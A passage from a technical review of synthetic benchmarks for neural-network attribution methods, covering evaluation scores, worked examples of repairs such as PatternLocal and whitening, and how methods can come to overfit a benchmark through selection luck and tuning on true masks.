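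Arras and colleagues make the same criticism of IoU, which favours maps that cover the whole object. They say their own scores, the mass share and the top-$k$ share, don't have this problem. This is true of the mass share but not of the top-$k$ share, since map A lost two thirds of its top-3 share for missing two features.

The opposite risk is that a score with no penalty for misses can't detect an incomplete explanation. Map A would keep its perfect mass share even if the designer had confirmed with paired inputs that the network depends on all three features. Its misses would then be real errors, and an engineer who relied on it would overlook two features that can change the output. The mass share therefore works best with ground truth that may include features the network doesn't use. If the designer has measured each feature's effect on the network, a score that also penalises misses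 is fairer.

Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, measured how much various scores penalise misses. They took a perfect map of where people look in photographs, set some of its high values to zero, and recorded how far each score fell towards chance level. The formulas are largely the same as those used to score attributions.

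| Score | 25% of high values removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Earth mover's distance | 2% | 17% |
| Correlation | 15% | 50% |
| AUC | 17% | 60% |
| Similarity | 33% | 82% |

The earth mover's distance barely changed at first, because values from nearby pixels had to move only a short distance to fill the gaps. Similarity, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also used, adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel, so nearby pixels can't make up for a missing value. Such differences help explain how LIME could rank last by similarity and first by AUC on the same silhouettes.

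### What an average can conceal

Most benchmarks report an average over all test inputs, which can hide a class of inputs on which a method fails. Kim and colleagues looked for such classes with small images that contain up to three objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. There are 12 combinations, and the researchers trained networks on seven labelling rules. In one rule, if the large box is absent, the label depends on the letter. If the large box is present, the label depends only on whether the small box is there too.

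When the image had a letter and the small box, most methods correctly put more than half of their attribution on the letter. When the large box was present, they all clearly failed. For 13 of 15 methods, the worst condition was an image with the large box and the letter B but no small box. Most of these methods gave more attribution to the letter than to the large box, although the letter had no effect on the correct label.

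Some of this may come from the networks. The researchers checked that each network gave the right labels in every condition, but a letter can change a network's score without changing the label it gives. Testing the networks on paired inputs would reveal such changes.

In a synthetic benchmark, the average also depends on how often the designer has the generator produce each condition. Suppose one condition makes up 5% of the test images. A method that scores 0 there and 0.90 everywhere else averages 0.855, which beats a method that scores 0.85 throughout. Kim and colleagues therefore also report each method's lowest average over the conditions. They count a method as passing if its mass share is above 0.5. Only a version of DeepLIFT passed in every condition they counted for both of the simple rules, where the label depends on a single object.

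The average score on the worst condition is more useful than the score on the worst single image, which may just be an odd case. But each condition needs enough images. If scores within a condition have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of their average is about 0.013 with 500 images and 0.13 with five. With a dozen conditions of five images each, one will probably look bad by chance.

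### What to read besides the score

A developer can break results down by condition to see where to look for a fault. On CLEVR-XAI's simple questions, the plain gradient had an average mass share of 0.49, compared with 0.85 for LRP. When Arras and colleagues kept only questions about large, clearly visible objects, the averages rose to 0.82 and 0.91. Most of the gap therefore came from small or partly hidden objects. Some improvement is automatic, because even a uniform map puts more of its mass on a larger object, but this can't explain why the gradient gained so much more than LRP.

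An average score can also hide how much the scores vary. On the bird silhouettes of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, Integrated Gradients averaged 0.38 for similarity, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Scores between 0 and 1 with that average can't have a standard deviation above $\sqrt{0.38 \times 0.62} = 0.49$. They get close to that limit only if most of them are near 0 or near 1. The method was apparently almost right on some birds and almost entirely wrong on others, with few in between. A developer would want to know what the birds in each group have in common.

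Reading two scores together can help identify the kind of error. A high mass share with a low top-$k$ share suggests that the method finds only part of the answer, like map A. A low mass share with a high top-$k$ share suggests that it ranks features well but spreads attribution too widely, like map B. If both are low, the attribution is mostly in the wrong place. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting several scores, including where they disagree.

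A low score doesn't show where the misplaced attribution went, so the developer has to look at the maps. Kim and colleagues printed maps from each method's worst conditions. They also compared the maps that Integrated Gradients, one of the best methods in their study, produced for networks trained on different rules. Each map highlighted nearly every object, so a user could not have told which rule a network had learned.

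Developers should choose these maps at random from the worst conditions, since a few hand-picked examples can make any method look good. They should also show them all on the same colour scale. Bylinskii and colleagues note that contrast strongly affects how people judge such maps. Faint attribution spread over a large background is easy to overlook, even when it adds up to 40% of the total, as in map B.

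## How have developers used a benchmark to find and repair a fault?

From a low score alone, a developer can't tell why a method failed. Finding out takes a loop of four steps:

1. Isolate the failure in the smallest example that still shows it.
2. Explain what in the method causes it.
3. Change the method to remove that cause.
4. Check that the scores improve where the explanation predicts, and nowhere else.

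Developers often skip the fourth step or do only half of it. A change can raise the average score for reasons unrelated to the fault, as blurring does when the planted features are neighbours. If a repair for correlated features helps just as much when the features are independent, the method has improved, but the developer still doesn't know why.

An improvement on the benchmark that exposed the fault is weaker evidence for a repair than an improvement on a different benchmark, because the repair may depend on peculiarities of the first.

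### Carrying the linear pattern into deep networks

Researchers have used benchmarks more than once to find and repair faults in how methods handle suppressor variables. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, started from a two-channel example that is essentially the same as the heartbeat example. Gradients return the weights, (1, −1), and LRP returns the weights times the input, so both give credit to the channel that contains only noise. They argued that a method for deep networks should at least work on a linear model, since that is the simplest neural network.

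Haufe's pattern solves the linear case. To extend it, Kindermans and colleagues computed a separate pattern for every neuron in the network, treating the neuron's inputs as its features. Neurons followed by a ReLU need extra care. The ReLU turns negative outputs into zero, so the neuron's weights only have to cancel noise when the output is positive. The pattern for that case is

$$a_+ = \frac{E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y]}{w^\top\big(E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y]\big)},$$

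where $w$ is the neuron's weights, $y$ is its output before the ReLU, and $E_+$ is an average over the inputs that make $y$ positive.

PatternNet runs the usual backward pass for gradients with $a_+$ in place of $w$. PatternAttribution uses the feature-by-feature product of $w$ and $a_+$ instead. In the heartbeat example, the input (3, 1) has an output of 2, the weights are (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0), so PatternAttribution gives (2, 0).

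Unlike the two-channel example, the main experiments had no known answer. Kindermans and colleagues explained VGG16's classifications of photographs, then replaced 9 × 9 patches with their average colour, starting with the patches that had the highest attribution. The network's confidence fell fastest when they used the ReLU version of the pattern. The plain linear pattern did worse than the older methods and beat only a random order. Removal-based scores like this one can reward a method for crediting suppressors, so the experiment was a poor test of whether the repair had worked.

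XAI-TRIS later provided a better test. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did poorly on its images when the shapes moved, but Clark and colleagues found them the best of all methods on the XOR task. Both results make sense if the patterns are averages over the training images. In the XOR task, the T and the L are in the same place in every image, so the averages reproduce both shapes. When the shapes move, the averages probably blur them across the whole image.

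### A local version of the pattern

Gjølbye and colleagues responded by computing a new pattern for each input. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with a linear approximation of the model, with weights $w$, around the input $x_\star$, such as the one LIME fits. It then uses the training data near $x_\star$ to calculate how strongly each feature varies with that approximation's output.

Let $h(x)$ be the input in simplified form, such as a list of superpixel values, and let $\tilde y = w^\top h(x)$ be the output of the linear approximation. The attribution is

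$$a = \arg\min_u \; E_x\Big[\Pi(h(x))\,\big\|h(x) - u\,\tilde y\big\|^2\Big] + \lambda\,Q(u).$$

The kernel $\Pi$ gives more weight to training examples close to $x_\star$, and $Q$ penalises large attributions so that the result is stable when there are few such examples. If $Q$ is the sum of squares and the features are centred, the solution is

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\Pi[h(x), \tilde y]}{\mathrm{Var}_\Pi[\tilde y] + \lambda},$$

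where the covariance and variance use the kernel's weights. With equal weights and $\lambda = 0$, this is Haufe's pattern for the local approximation.

The researchers illustrate the method with three features:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d.$$

The signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ and the disturbance $d$ are independent normal variables with mean 0. The label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$, so this is an XOR problem with a suppressor, $x_3$. The ideal model computes

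$$f(x) = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2.$$

Its gradient is $(x_2 + x_3,\; x_1 - x_3,\; x_1 - x_2 - 2x_3)$, which equals $(s_2,\; s_1,\; s_1 - s_2)$. At the input $x_\star = (3, 0, 1)$, where $s_1 = 2$, $s_2 = 1$ and $d = 1$, the gradient is $(1, 2, 1)$, so the suppressor $x_3$ gets as much credit as $x_1$.

For PatternLocal, the output of the linear approximation at any other point is

$$\tilde y = x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 = s_1 + 2s_2.$$

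The disturbance has cancelled out. If the disturbance is independent of $s_1$ and $s_2$, its covariance with $\tilde y$ is zero, and so is the suppressor's attribution. When $d$ has variance 1, the full attribution is $(0.2, 0.4, 0)$. The disturbance cancels at every input because the gradient always satisfies $w_1 - w_2 + w_3 = 0$.

### When the zero is exact

Gjølbye and colleagues state this result for any kernel that depends only on the distance from $x_\star$. But their derivation uses the covariances of the whole population, and applying a kernel changes those covariances.

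For points close to $x_\star$, the first feature, $s_1 + d$, is close to 3, so points with a large $d$ tend to have a small $s_1$. The second feature, $s_2 - d$, is close to 0, so points with a large $d$ also tend to have a large $s_2$. The disturbance $d$ is therefore correlated with both signals near $x_\star$, even though all three are independent in the population.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|x - x_\star\|^2 / 2b^2)$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features in the population, their covariance matrix under the kernel is $(\Sigma^{-1} + I/b^2)^{-1}$. With $\lambda = 0$ and $d$ still of variance 1, this gives:

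| Kernel width $b$ | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ | Attribution to $x_3$ | Suppressor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 17% |
| Close to zero | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 25% |

In the last row, the attribution is proportional to the gradient again, so the repair no longer has an effect. The suppressor's attribution is exactly zero only when the kernel is so wide that it isn't local. In their own simulation with 2,500 samples, the researchers describe its attribution as "(almost) zero", which fits a fairly wide kernel.

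The formula with covariances also assumes that the features are centred within each neighbourhood. If a developer centres them only over the whole dataset, the formula returns the input divided by $\tilde y$ when the kernel is very narrow. Clark and colleagues used the input itself as one of their uninformative controls.

Users of PatternLocal therefore face a trade-off. A wide kernel removes suppressors but, like PatternNet, relies on averages over the whole dataset. A narrow kernel follows the model more closely around one input but doesn't remove the suppressors. A wide kernel has no disadvantage in the three-feature example, because the disturbance enters the features in the same way everywhere, but it could have a large one on images in which the shapes move.

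### Where the gains appeared

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on the linear, XOR and RIGID tasks from XAI-TRIS, with 40,000 images per dataset and networks that were at least 90% accurate. They tuned each method's settings in up to 200 trials on validation images, keeping those that brought the attributions closest to the true masks. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, including a kernel width between 0.5 and 30, while LIME had one, and DeepLIFT and plain gradients had none. The tuning therefore favoured PatternLocal, and a user with real data couldn't repeat it because it requires the true masks.

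PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on XOR and RIGID. This gain was measured on XAI-TRIS, the same benchmark that had already exposed PatternNet's weakness. Haufe is an author of both the XAI-TRIS and PatternLocal papers.

The best check of the explanation is a smaller experiment on XOR images. The researchers held the signal strength at 0.2 and gradually replaced white noise with correlated noise, which creates suppressors. Every other method got worse as the correlation increased, while PatternLocal stayed about the same, so its lead over LIME grew. The original XAI-TRIS comparison is weaker evidence for the explanation because its signal strength usually changed along with the noise.

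But PatternLocal also helped where the explanation predicts no gain. In the example maps, its advantage was clearest on white noise, which contains no suppressors. A likely reason is that the pixels of a shape brighten and darken together across the training images, while white noise varies independently from pixel to pixel. A regression over many images will pick out the shape and average away the noise, whether or not there is a suppressor. Some of PatternLocal's lead over LIME probably comes from this, and a developer could measure how much by reporting the gain on white noise separately.

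### Why edge filters did so well

On RIGID images with correlated noise, PatternLocal was much better than the other attribution methods but no better than, and sometimes worse than, two edge filters, Sobel and Laplace. An edge filter highlights places where brightness changes suddenly. It uses only the image, so it gives the same map for every network, including an untrained one.

Gjølbye and colleagues explain that the shapes in this task have sharp lines, which are especially easy for a filter to detect. Clark and colleagues, who had seen the same result, also blame the strong signal, which made the shapes far more conspicuous than most objects in real images.

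Two details of the design support these explanations. First, the generator blurs the correlated noise much more heavily than the shapes, so the outline of a shape is almost the only sudden change in the picture. In white noise, brightness changes sharply at every pixel, and the filters lose their advantage. Second, the lines of the RIGID shapes are 4 pixels thick, compared with 8 in the other tasks, so an outline covers or nearly touches most of the shape.

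When a filter that ignores the network gets the best score on a task, a high score is poor evidence that a method describes the network. A developer could still use the task to check whether a method scatters attribution over the background. The result may also apply to other benchmarks, since *Feature salience* (2026) reports that attributions depended far more on low-level properties of the test images than on what was informative for the task.

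### Lesions in brain scans

To test PatternLocal on more complex backgrounds, Gjølbye and colleagues used brain scans with three to five artificial lesions each. The network had to tell whether the lesions were compact or irregular in shape. The researchers divided each of the 7,500 images into superpixels before applying LIME and PatternLocal.

They scored the maps twice, first with all attributions and then with only those above 0.9 on a scale normalised to 1. In the table, distance is the earth mover's distance from the true lesions, and error is the share of attribution that falls outside them. Lower is better for both.

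| Method | Distance, all | Distance, above 0.9 | Error, all | Error, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 97% | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 97% | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 89% | 54% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.185 | 96% | 100% |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 0.276 | 95% | 100% |

With all the attribution included, PatternLocal beats only LIME and does worse than even the edge filters. If only the attribution above the cutoff is included, it has the smallest distance of the nine methods in the study. However, Integrated Gradients still puts more of its attribution on the lesions, although its results vary widely between images. The researchers argue that the comparison with the cutoff is more realistic because users tend to look only at the most important superpixels. That is reasonable, but their conclusion that PatternLocal consistently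 outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks depends on the cutoff.

The method also needs enough training images that resemble the one being explained, with their contents in roughly the same positions, as in brain scans but not holiday photographs.

### Removing the correlations first

Suppressors exist only because features are correlated, so another possible repair is to remove the correlations before training. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tried this on small XAI-TRIS images in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes all features uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. The researchers compared four whitening methods and a related technique that replaces each feature with the part that the others can't predict.

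The three best transformations raised the average score of 16 attribution methods on correlated noise almost to the level on white noise, but the gains varied greatly across methods and networks. The researchers also had to train a new network on each transformed dataset, so this repair cannot help someone who has to explain an existing model.

The heartbeat example shows why whitening may help only partly. The best linear model gives the two original channels weights of equal size, (1, −1). After symmetric whitening, which keeps the new features as close as possible to the old ones, the best weights are in the ratio 2 to −1, so the second feature keeps half its relative weight. Whitening also mixes some of the first channel into the second feature, which then carries part of the signal. Crediting that feature is therefore correct, but a user will still read the map as crediting the original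 second channel, which is pure heartbeat.

Cholesky whitening processes the features in sequence, so its result depends on their order. The suppressor's weight drops to zero if the suppressor comes first, but the two weights remain equal in size if it comes second. For an image, the order is just the one in which the program reads the pixels.

### Finding the right moment but the wrong feature

A second kind of fault appears in time series with several features, such as a patient's pulse, temperature and blood pressure measured every hour. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) generated series as grids of 50 features by 50 time steps. They planted the signal by adding a constant to certain cells for one class and subtracting it for the other. They combined ten layouts of these cells with seven kinds of background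 to make 70 datasets.

Most methods found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every feature at those times, including the uninformative ones. To find the cause, Ismail and colleagues gave the same data to two kinds of network. One treated the data as an image with time and features as its two dimensions. The other, a temporal convolutional network, moved along the time axis and took in all 50 features at each step. Attribution maps for the first network were fairly accurate, while those for the second had the fault. The maps improved again when the researchers rearranged the data into one long series with a single feature.

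They concluded that methods fail when a network handles time and features differently, though they call the exact mechanism an open question. Their repair, temporal saliency rescaling, scores the two separately. If $R(X)$ is the map that an existing method produces for the input $X$, the importance of time step $t$ is the total change in the map after setting that step to zero:

$$\Delta_t = \sum_{i,u} \big|R_{i,u}(X) - R_{i,u}(X_{\text{without } t})\big|.$$

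The importance of feature $i$, $\Delta_i$, is the corresponding change after setting that feature to zero. The final attribution of each cell is $\Delta_i \times \Delta_t$. To save time, the program skips the second step wherever $\Delta_t$ is low.

Ismail and colleagues measured the gain on the same datasets that had revealed the fault. For plain gradients on the temporal network, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.331 to 0.399 when the planted cells formed a box in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when the box moved between examples. SmoothGrad showed no clear gain, probably because its random noise changes the map even when the removed cells don't matter.

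These figures combine time and features, so they don't show whether the gain came from choosing better features, as the explanation predicts. Scoring time and features separately before and after the repair would test this directly. The explanation also predicts little or no gain for the network that treats the grid as a picture.

The product may suit these datasets unusually well. In the published formula, zeroing a feature removes it from the whole series, so the feature has the same $\Delta_i$ at every time step. If pulse matters only in the first hour and temperature only in the second, both features and both hours get high scores. The product is then also high for temperature in the first hour and pulse in the second, when neither matters. This error can't occur with a rectangular box of planted cells, because every important feature matters at every important time. The researchers also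 showed improved maps for handwritten digits, which aren't rectangles, but the figures above are for boxes.

### Slopes in directions that no DNA sequence can take

A developer can also find a fault by reasoning about how a network receives its data, and then use a benchmark only to test the explanation. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) did this for DNA in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*. Programs usually represent each letter of a DNA sequence by four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T. The number for the letter present is 1 and the others are 0, so the four always add up to 1.

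The four numbers never add up to anything else in a network's inputs, so training doesn't constrain its output for other totals. The gradient still includes a slope for raising all four numbers at once. This slope is largely an accident of training and adds noise to the attributions.

The repair is to subtract the average of the four slopes at each position:

$$G^{\text{corrected}}_{l,a} = G_{l,a} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{a'} G_{l,a'}.$$

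For example, slopes of (2.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5) become (1, 0, 0, −1). The correction loses nothing useful. A mutation lowers one input number from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so its estimated effect depends only on the difference between their slopes, which the correction doesn't change.

Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters. The program that generated the sequences had inserted short patterns that certain proteins bind to, so the researchers knew which positions mattered. They trained four kinds of network 50 times each, and the correction consistently improved the attributions on three scores. It helped Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad as well as plain gradients.

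They then checked whether the gain came from the positions where they expected it. The angle between the gradient and the set of permitted inputs measures how much of the gradient is this kind of noise. In the example above, it is 65°. In a typical attribution map, 5–15% of positions had an angle above 60°, and 20–40% had one above 30°. At positions with larger angles, attributions improved as predicted, becoming more accurate inside the inserted patterns and smaller in the background. Networks that started training with larger random weights also had larger angles, which is consistent with the noise being left over from those initial weights.

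The explanation also implies that no repair is needed for methods that mutate each letter in turn and compare the network's outputs. These methods only use real sequences, so the network's behaviour on other inputs can't affect them.

The real DNA data had no known answer, so the researchers compared each network's map with the average over 50 networks. The correction brought the maps closer to this average, which shows that the removed slopes differ from one network to the next. But removing any component that cancels out across networks would do the same, so this result can't show that the corrected maps are right, and the artificial sequences are better evidence. The researchers also warn that the correction is not a "magic bullet", since attributions contain noise from other sources.

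### Filtering out noise features in tables

On tables, a common fault is that gradient times input gives credit to columns that have nothing to do with the label. *AGOP-IxG* proposes a filter based on the gradients of the whole training set. If $g_i$ is the gradient for training example $i$, the method computes

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g_i g_i^\top$$

and finds the directions in which the gradients are largest overall. It discards every direction whose strength is below 1% of the strongest. It then multiplies the gradient for a new input by what remains of $M$, and by the input's distance from the average example.

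The paper tests this on three synthetic datasets, each with 20 columns, of which 5 or 6 determine the label. The table below shows the share of attribution that fell on the other columns.

| Task | Gradient times input | AGOP-IxG | Directions kept, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.299 | 0.066 | 2 |
| Sparse non-linear | 0.461 | 0.244 | 12 |
| Interactions | 0.536 | 0.402 | 19 |

According to the paper, the improvement is a sign that discarding weak directions removes noise, but the last column of the table makes this doubtful. In the interaction task, the filter discards only one of 20 directions, yet the share on irrelevant columns still falls by a quarter. The gain there must come mostly from multiplying by $M$, which strengthens directions that matter across the training set. The developer could check this by keeping all 20 directions and measuring how much of the gain remains.

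A larger problem is that the networks may not compute the same function as the generator. On the two non-linear tasks, the networks reached 100% accuracy on training labels that contained random noise, but only about 85% on new examples. They had memorised some of the noise, probably by using irrelevant columns. An attribution method that marks those columns as important may therefore be describing the network correctly.

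The filter may even hide what the network does. Suppose there are two features and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the gradient at some input is (1, 0), the filtered gradient is (1, 0.5). The second feature gets credit because it tends to matter together with the first elsewhere in the data, even though changing it slightly has no effect at this input. This credit would be an error under a test based on interventions, but it may improve the score on a test based on the generator.

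The paper measured both the fault and the gain on the same three generators, though it tuned no settings. In remove-and-retrain tests on two real datasets, AGOP-IxG came last of five methods on one and third on the other. The differences were small, and the paper notes that this score evaluates an average ranking of the columns, not individual attributions. These results don't confirm the gain, but they aren't strong evidence against it either.

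### Sharpening class activation maps

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* uses its synthetic benchmark to choose a score rather than a method. The paper addresses the blurriness of class activation maps. A network's last layers may have a grid of only 7 × 7 cells, which is too coarse to show the border of a skin lesion. Earlier layers have finer grids, such as 56 × 56, but their maps are noisy.

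The benchmark consists of coloured circles, squares and triangles on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All classes share the same backgrounds, so only the shape can reveal the class. The researchers ran ten attribution methods on four networks and looked for a score that needs no answer key but agrees with the true masks. The best was their own, ARCC:

$$\text{ARCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \dfrac{1}{1 - \text{complexity}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{ROAD}}}.$$

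Coherency is high if masking the image with the map leaves the map unchanged. Complexity is the average value of the map, so maps with lower values score better. ROAD compares the network's confidence after removing the least important pixels with its confidence after removing the most important ones. An older version of the score used a cruder removal test, and a map with the value 0.5 almost everywhere could get a misleadingly good score.

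The proposed repair, RefineCAM, multiplies the map from an early layer by the maps from all later layers. A pixel keeps a high value only if it has one in every layer's map. The researchers tested it on 1,000 photographs using ARCC. For Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, the score rose from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet-18 but fell from 0.15 to 0.07 on Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer. Across five kinds of map and four networks, RefineCAM raised the score in 13 of 20 cases. Four of the seven failures were on the transformer, and the score for Guided Grad-CAM fell on every network.

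The gain was measured on different data from the benchmark, but it is less convincing than such a result would normally be, because ARCC gives smaller maps higher scores and multiplying values between 0 and 1 usually makes a map smaller. If coherency is 0.8 and ROAD is 0.4, reducing complexity from 0.5 to 0.2 raises ARCC from 0.52 to 0.60, even if the map is no better at finding the important pixels. The comparison is also with unrefined maps from the earliest stage of each network, not with the last-layer maps that most people use. The researchers already had images with true masks and very small shapes, and scoring RefineCAM and the usual last-layer maps on those would have tested more directly whether RefineCAM finds fine detail.

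## How can a method come to fit the benchmark, and what prevents it?

A developer who changes a method, reads its benchmark score and keeps every change that raises it will end up with a high score. Part of the rise may come from better attributions. The rest is fit to the benchmark, and it disappears when someone uses the method elsewhere. A method can come to fit a benchmark because the developer

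- picks the luckiest of many noisy scores,
- tunes settings on true masks, which no user will have,
- keeps changes that work only because of regularities in the generator, or
- uses a benchmark that defines importance in the same way as the method.

Generating new test images is the easiest remedy, but it works only against luck.

### The luckiest of 50 variants

Suppose a developer tries 50 variants of a method, and all of them have the same true quality, 0.70. Each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of the 50 errors is below $z$ standard deviations only if all 50 are, which has probability $\Phi(z)^{50}$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With $\varphi$ for the normal density, the largest error is on average

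$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \cdot 50\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{49}\,dz \approx 2.25$$

standard deviations. The winner therefore scores about $0.70 + 2.25 \times 0.02 = 0.745$, though it is no better than the other 49.

| Variants tried | Largest error, in standard deviations | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.723 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.745 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 0.761 |

Trying ten times as many variants adds less than 0.02 to the inflation, whereas halving the measurement error halves the inflation. A developer therefore usually gains more by measuring each variant more precisely than by trying fewer variants.

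Errors are rarely independent when all variants are tested on the same images, because an easy batch raises every score. This shared error doesn't affect which variant scores highest. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so $\rho = 0.75$ halves it and the highest score is about 0.722.

To reduce the error, the developer has to know where it comes from. Let $\sigma_{\text{net}}$ be the standard deviation of a method's average score between networks trained from different random starting weights, and $\sigma_{\text{img}}$ the standard deviation between images for one network. With $M$ networks and $N$ images for each, the variance of the overall average is

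$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{net}}^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{img}}^2}{MN}.$$

If $\sigma_{\text{net}} = 0.04$, $\sigma_{\text{img}} = 0.3$, $M = 4$ and $N = 1{,}000$, the standard error is 0.021. Raising $N$ to a million only lowers it to 0.020, but using 16 networks halves it. A developer who reports a small standard error from 10,000 images and one network has measured how well the method explains that network. This is enough if only that network needs explaining, but most papers make claims about a whole kind of network. For those claims, the retrained network is the independent unit. Clark and colleagues' finding that equally accurate networks can get very different attribution scores suggests that $\sigma_{\text{net}}$ is often large.

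The developer can easily remove the effect of luck by retesting the winner on new images and newly trained networks, where its expected score is 0.70 again. This takes only computing time on a synthetic benchmark, while researchers with real data may have to collect and label a new test set.

### Tuning on masks that users don't have

Many attribution methods have settings, such as a kernel width, a reference input or an amount of blur. If a developer chooses these settings by comparing maps with the true masks, as Gjølbye and colleagues did for PatternLocal, users without such masks may not be able to match the published score.

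A well-documented case comes from weakly supervised object localisation, a neighbouring field in which researchers train a network only on image labels, then use its maps to find the objects. Class activation maps were the standard method from 2016. Later methods hid or erased parts of the training images so that the network would respond to more of each object, and their papers reported large gains, such as a rise in accuracy from 49.4% to 62.3% on one collection of bird photographs. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) pointed out that researchers had used true boxes or masks to choose their settings, in some cases on the test images.

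Choe and colleagues then tuned class activation maps and five later methods equally, trying 30 random combinations of settings for each method with each of three networks on each of three datasets. They chose the best combination using a small set of images with known boxes or masks, then tested it on separate images. Class activation maps averaged 63.8%, and the later methods ranged from 1.1 points below that to 0.2 points above it. Class activation maps came first, at 61.2%, when scored with a revised measure, in a table reprinted in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

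Some of the earlier gains came from the choice of threshold for turning a map into a box. The older maps peaked sharply on, say, a duck's face, while the newer ones spread over its body, so the newer maps could give better boxes at a fixed threshold. When Choe and colleagues used the best threshold for each method, the difference mostly vanished.

Testing on new bird photographs would not have revealed the problem, because a threshold that suits one set will suit the next. The results for random settings better indicate what users without masks can expect. On the bird photographs, 66% of the random settings did worse than a blurred spot in the middle of the image.

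To keep a method from fitting the benchmark, a developer can choose its settings without masks, using published defaults or a rule that needs only what the user has, such as taking the average colour of the training images as the reference. Another option is to tune the settings on one generator and keep them for all others, which imitates a user who copies them from a paper. Methods with few settings have an advantage here. Choe and colleagues recommend plain class activation maps to anyone without masks, and a follow-up, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), also reports that these maps are stable across settings.

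The researchers also used the small set of masks to train a model that finds objects directly. It averaged 75.7%, far better than any of the six methods. Training such a model makes sense if the aim is to find objects. But like an edge filter, the model doesn't use the classifier, so its high score is no evidence about how the classifier works.

### Regularities of the generator

A method can benefit from the rules a program follows when it draws test images, without explaining the network any better. The edge filters that did so well on some XAI-TRIS images are an extreme case. A developer may get a similar advantage by accident, for instance by adding a blur, which raises the score when the planted features are next to each other. If the generator plants only solid squares, this gain will persist however many new images it draws.

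Fixed positions have a similar effect. Choe and colleagues tested a control method that places the same blurred spot in the centre of every image. It averaged 52.3%, about four fifths of the score of class activation maps, only because photographers tend to put objects in the middle. In a synthetic benchmark where the feature always appears in one of two places, a method could do even better by averaging its maps over many images.

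A method can also come to fit the benchmark by relying on its known background. In AttributionLab, Integrated Gradients passed only when the reference was the true background colour. A developer might therefore add a step that takes the most common colour in the image as the reference. This would work on every image from that generator, but not on a street scene, which has no uniform background.

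The remedy is a second generator, held out until development is finished. It should follow different rules from the first, such as those for the size, sharpness and position of the planted features and the texture of the background. Changing only the random seed of the old generator isn't enough. Ideally, someone who doesn't know how the method works would write the new generator. The developer also has to train new networks on the new generator's data and check them with paired inputs.

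The held-out generator must still produce the condition that the method was changed to handle. If a developer has fixed how the method handles suppressor variables, the gain should disappear on a generator with independent features, even if the fix is sound. Control methods can reveal a regularity that both generators share. If an edge filter scores well on both, the method's success on the second may also come from finding edges.

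### A shared definition of importance

A developer may believe that a feature's importance is the drop in output when grey replaces it. If they write a method that computes this drop and a benchmark that uses the same drop as ground truth, the method will score 1.00 on every generator, including held-out ones. The score confirms that the program has no bugs, but it can't show that replacing features with grey answers the user's question.

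The overlap is usually less obvious. The plain gradient's similarity of 0.98 in Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' table, for instance, probably arose because they changed each feature by a very small step. A method and a benchmark may also use the same rule to divide credit between interacting features, or both may ignore signs. Developers often don't notice such choices because they seem natural, so they are likely to repeat them when they write another generator.

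A method is less likely to fit a benchmark that someone else designed. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, tested how much this can matter in biostatistics. They took pairs of papers that each introduced a method for the same task, and evaluated each method using the other paper's data, competing methods and evaluation metrics.

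SFMEB and MBCdeg are methods for finding genes whose activity differs between two groups of patients, and the papers that introduced them relied mainly on simulated data. SFMEB had the best median score in 13 of 15 settings in its own paper's simulations, but it did worse than every competitor in 17 of 24 settings in MBCdeg's. MBCdeg did worse than every competitor in 10 of the 15 settings in SFMEB's simulations. When the researchers swapped only the data or only the competing methods, the data accounted for most of the change in results. The two sets of simulations differed in many details. For example, some of the SFMEB simulations included genes that were completely inactive in one group, while the MBCdeg simulations did not.

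The methods in the other pair group cancer patients into subtypes using real data. One did worse on the new design, while the other, NEMO, still did well. NEMO's authors had tested it on a design they had already published in a general comparison of methods, so they had less room to choose conditions that suited it.

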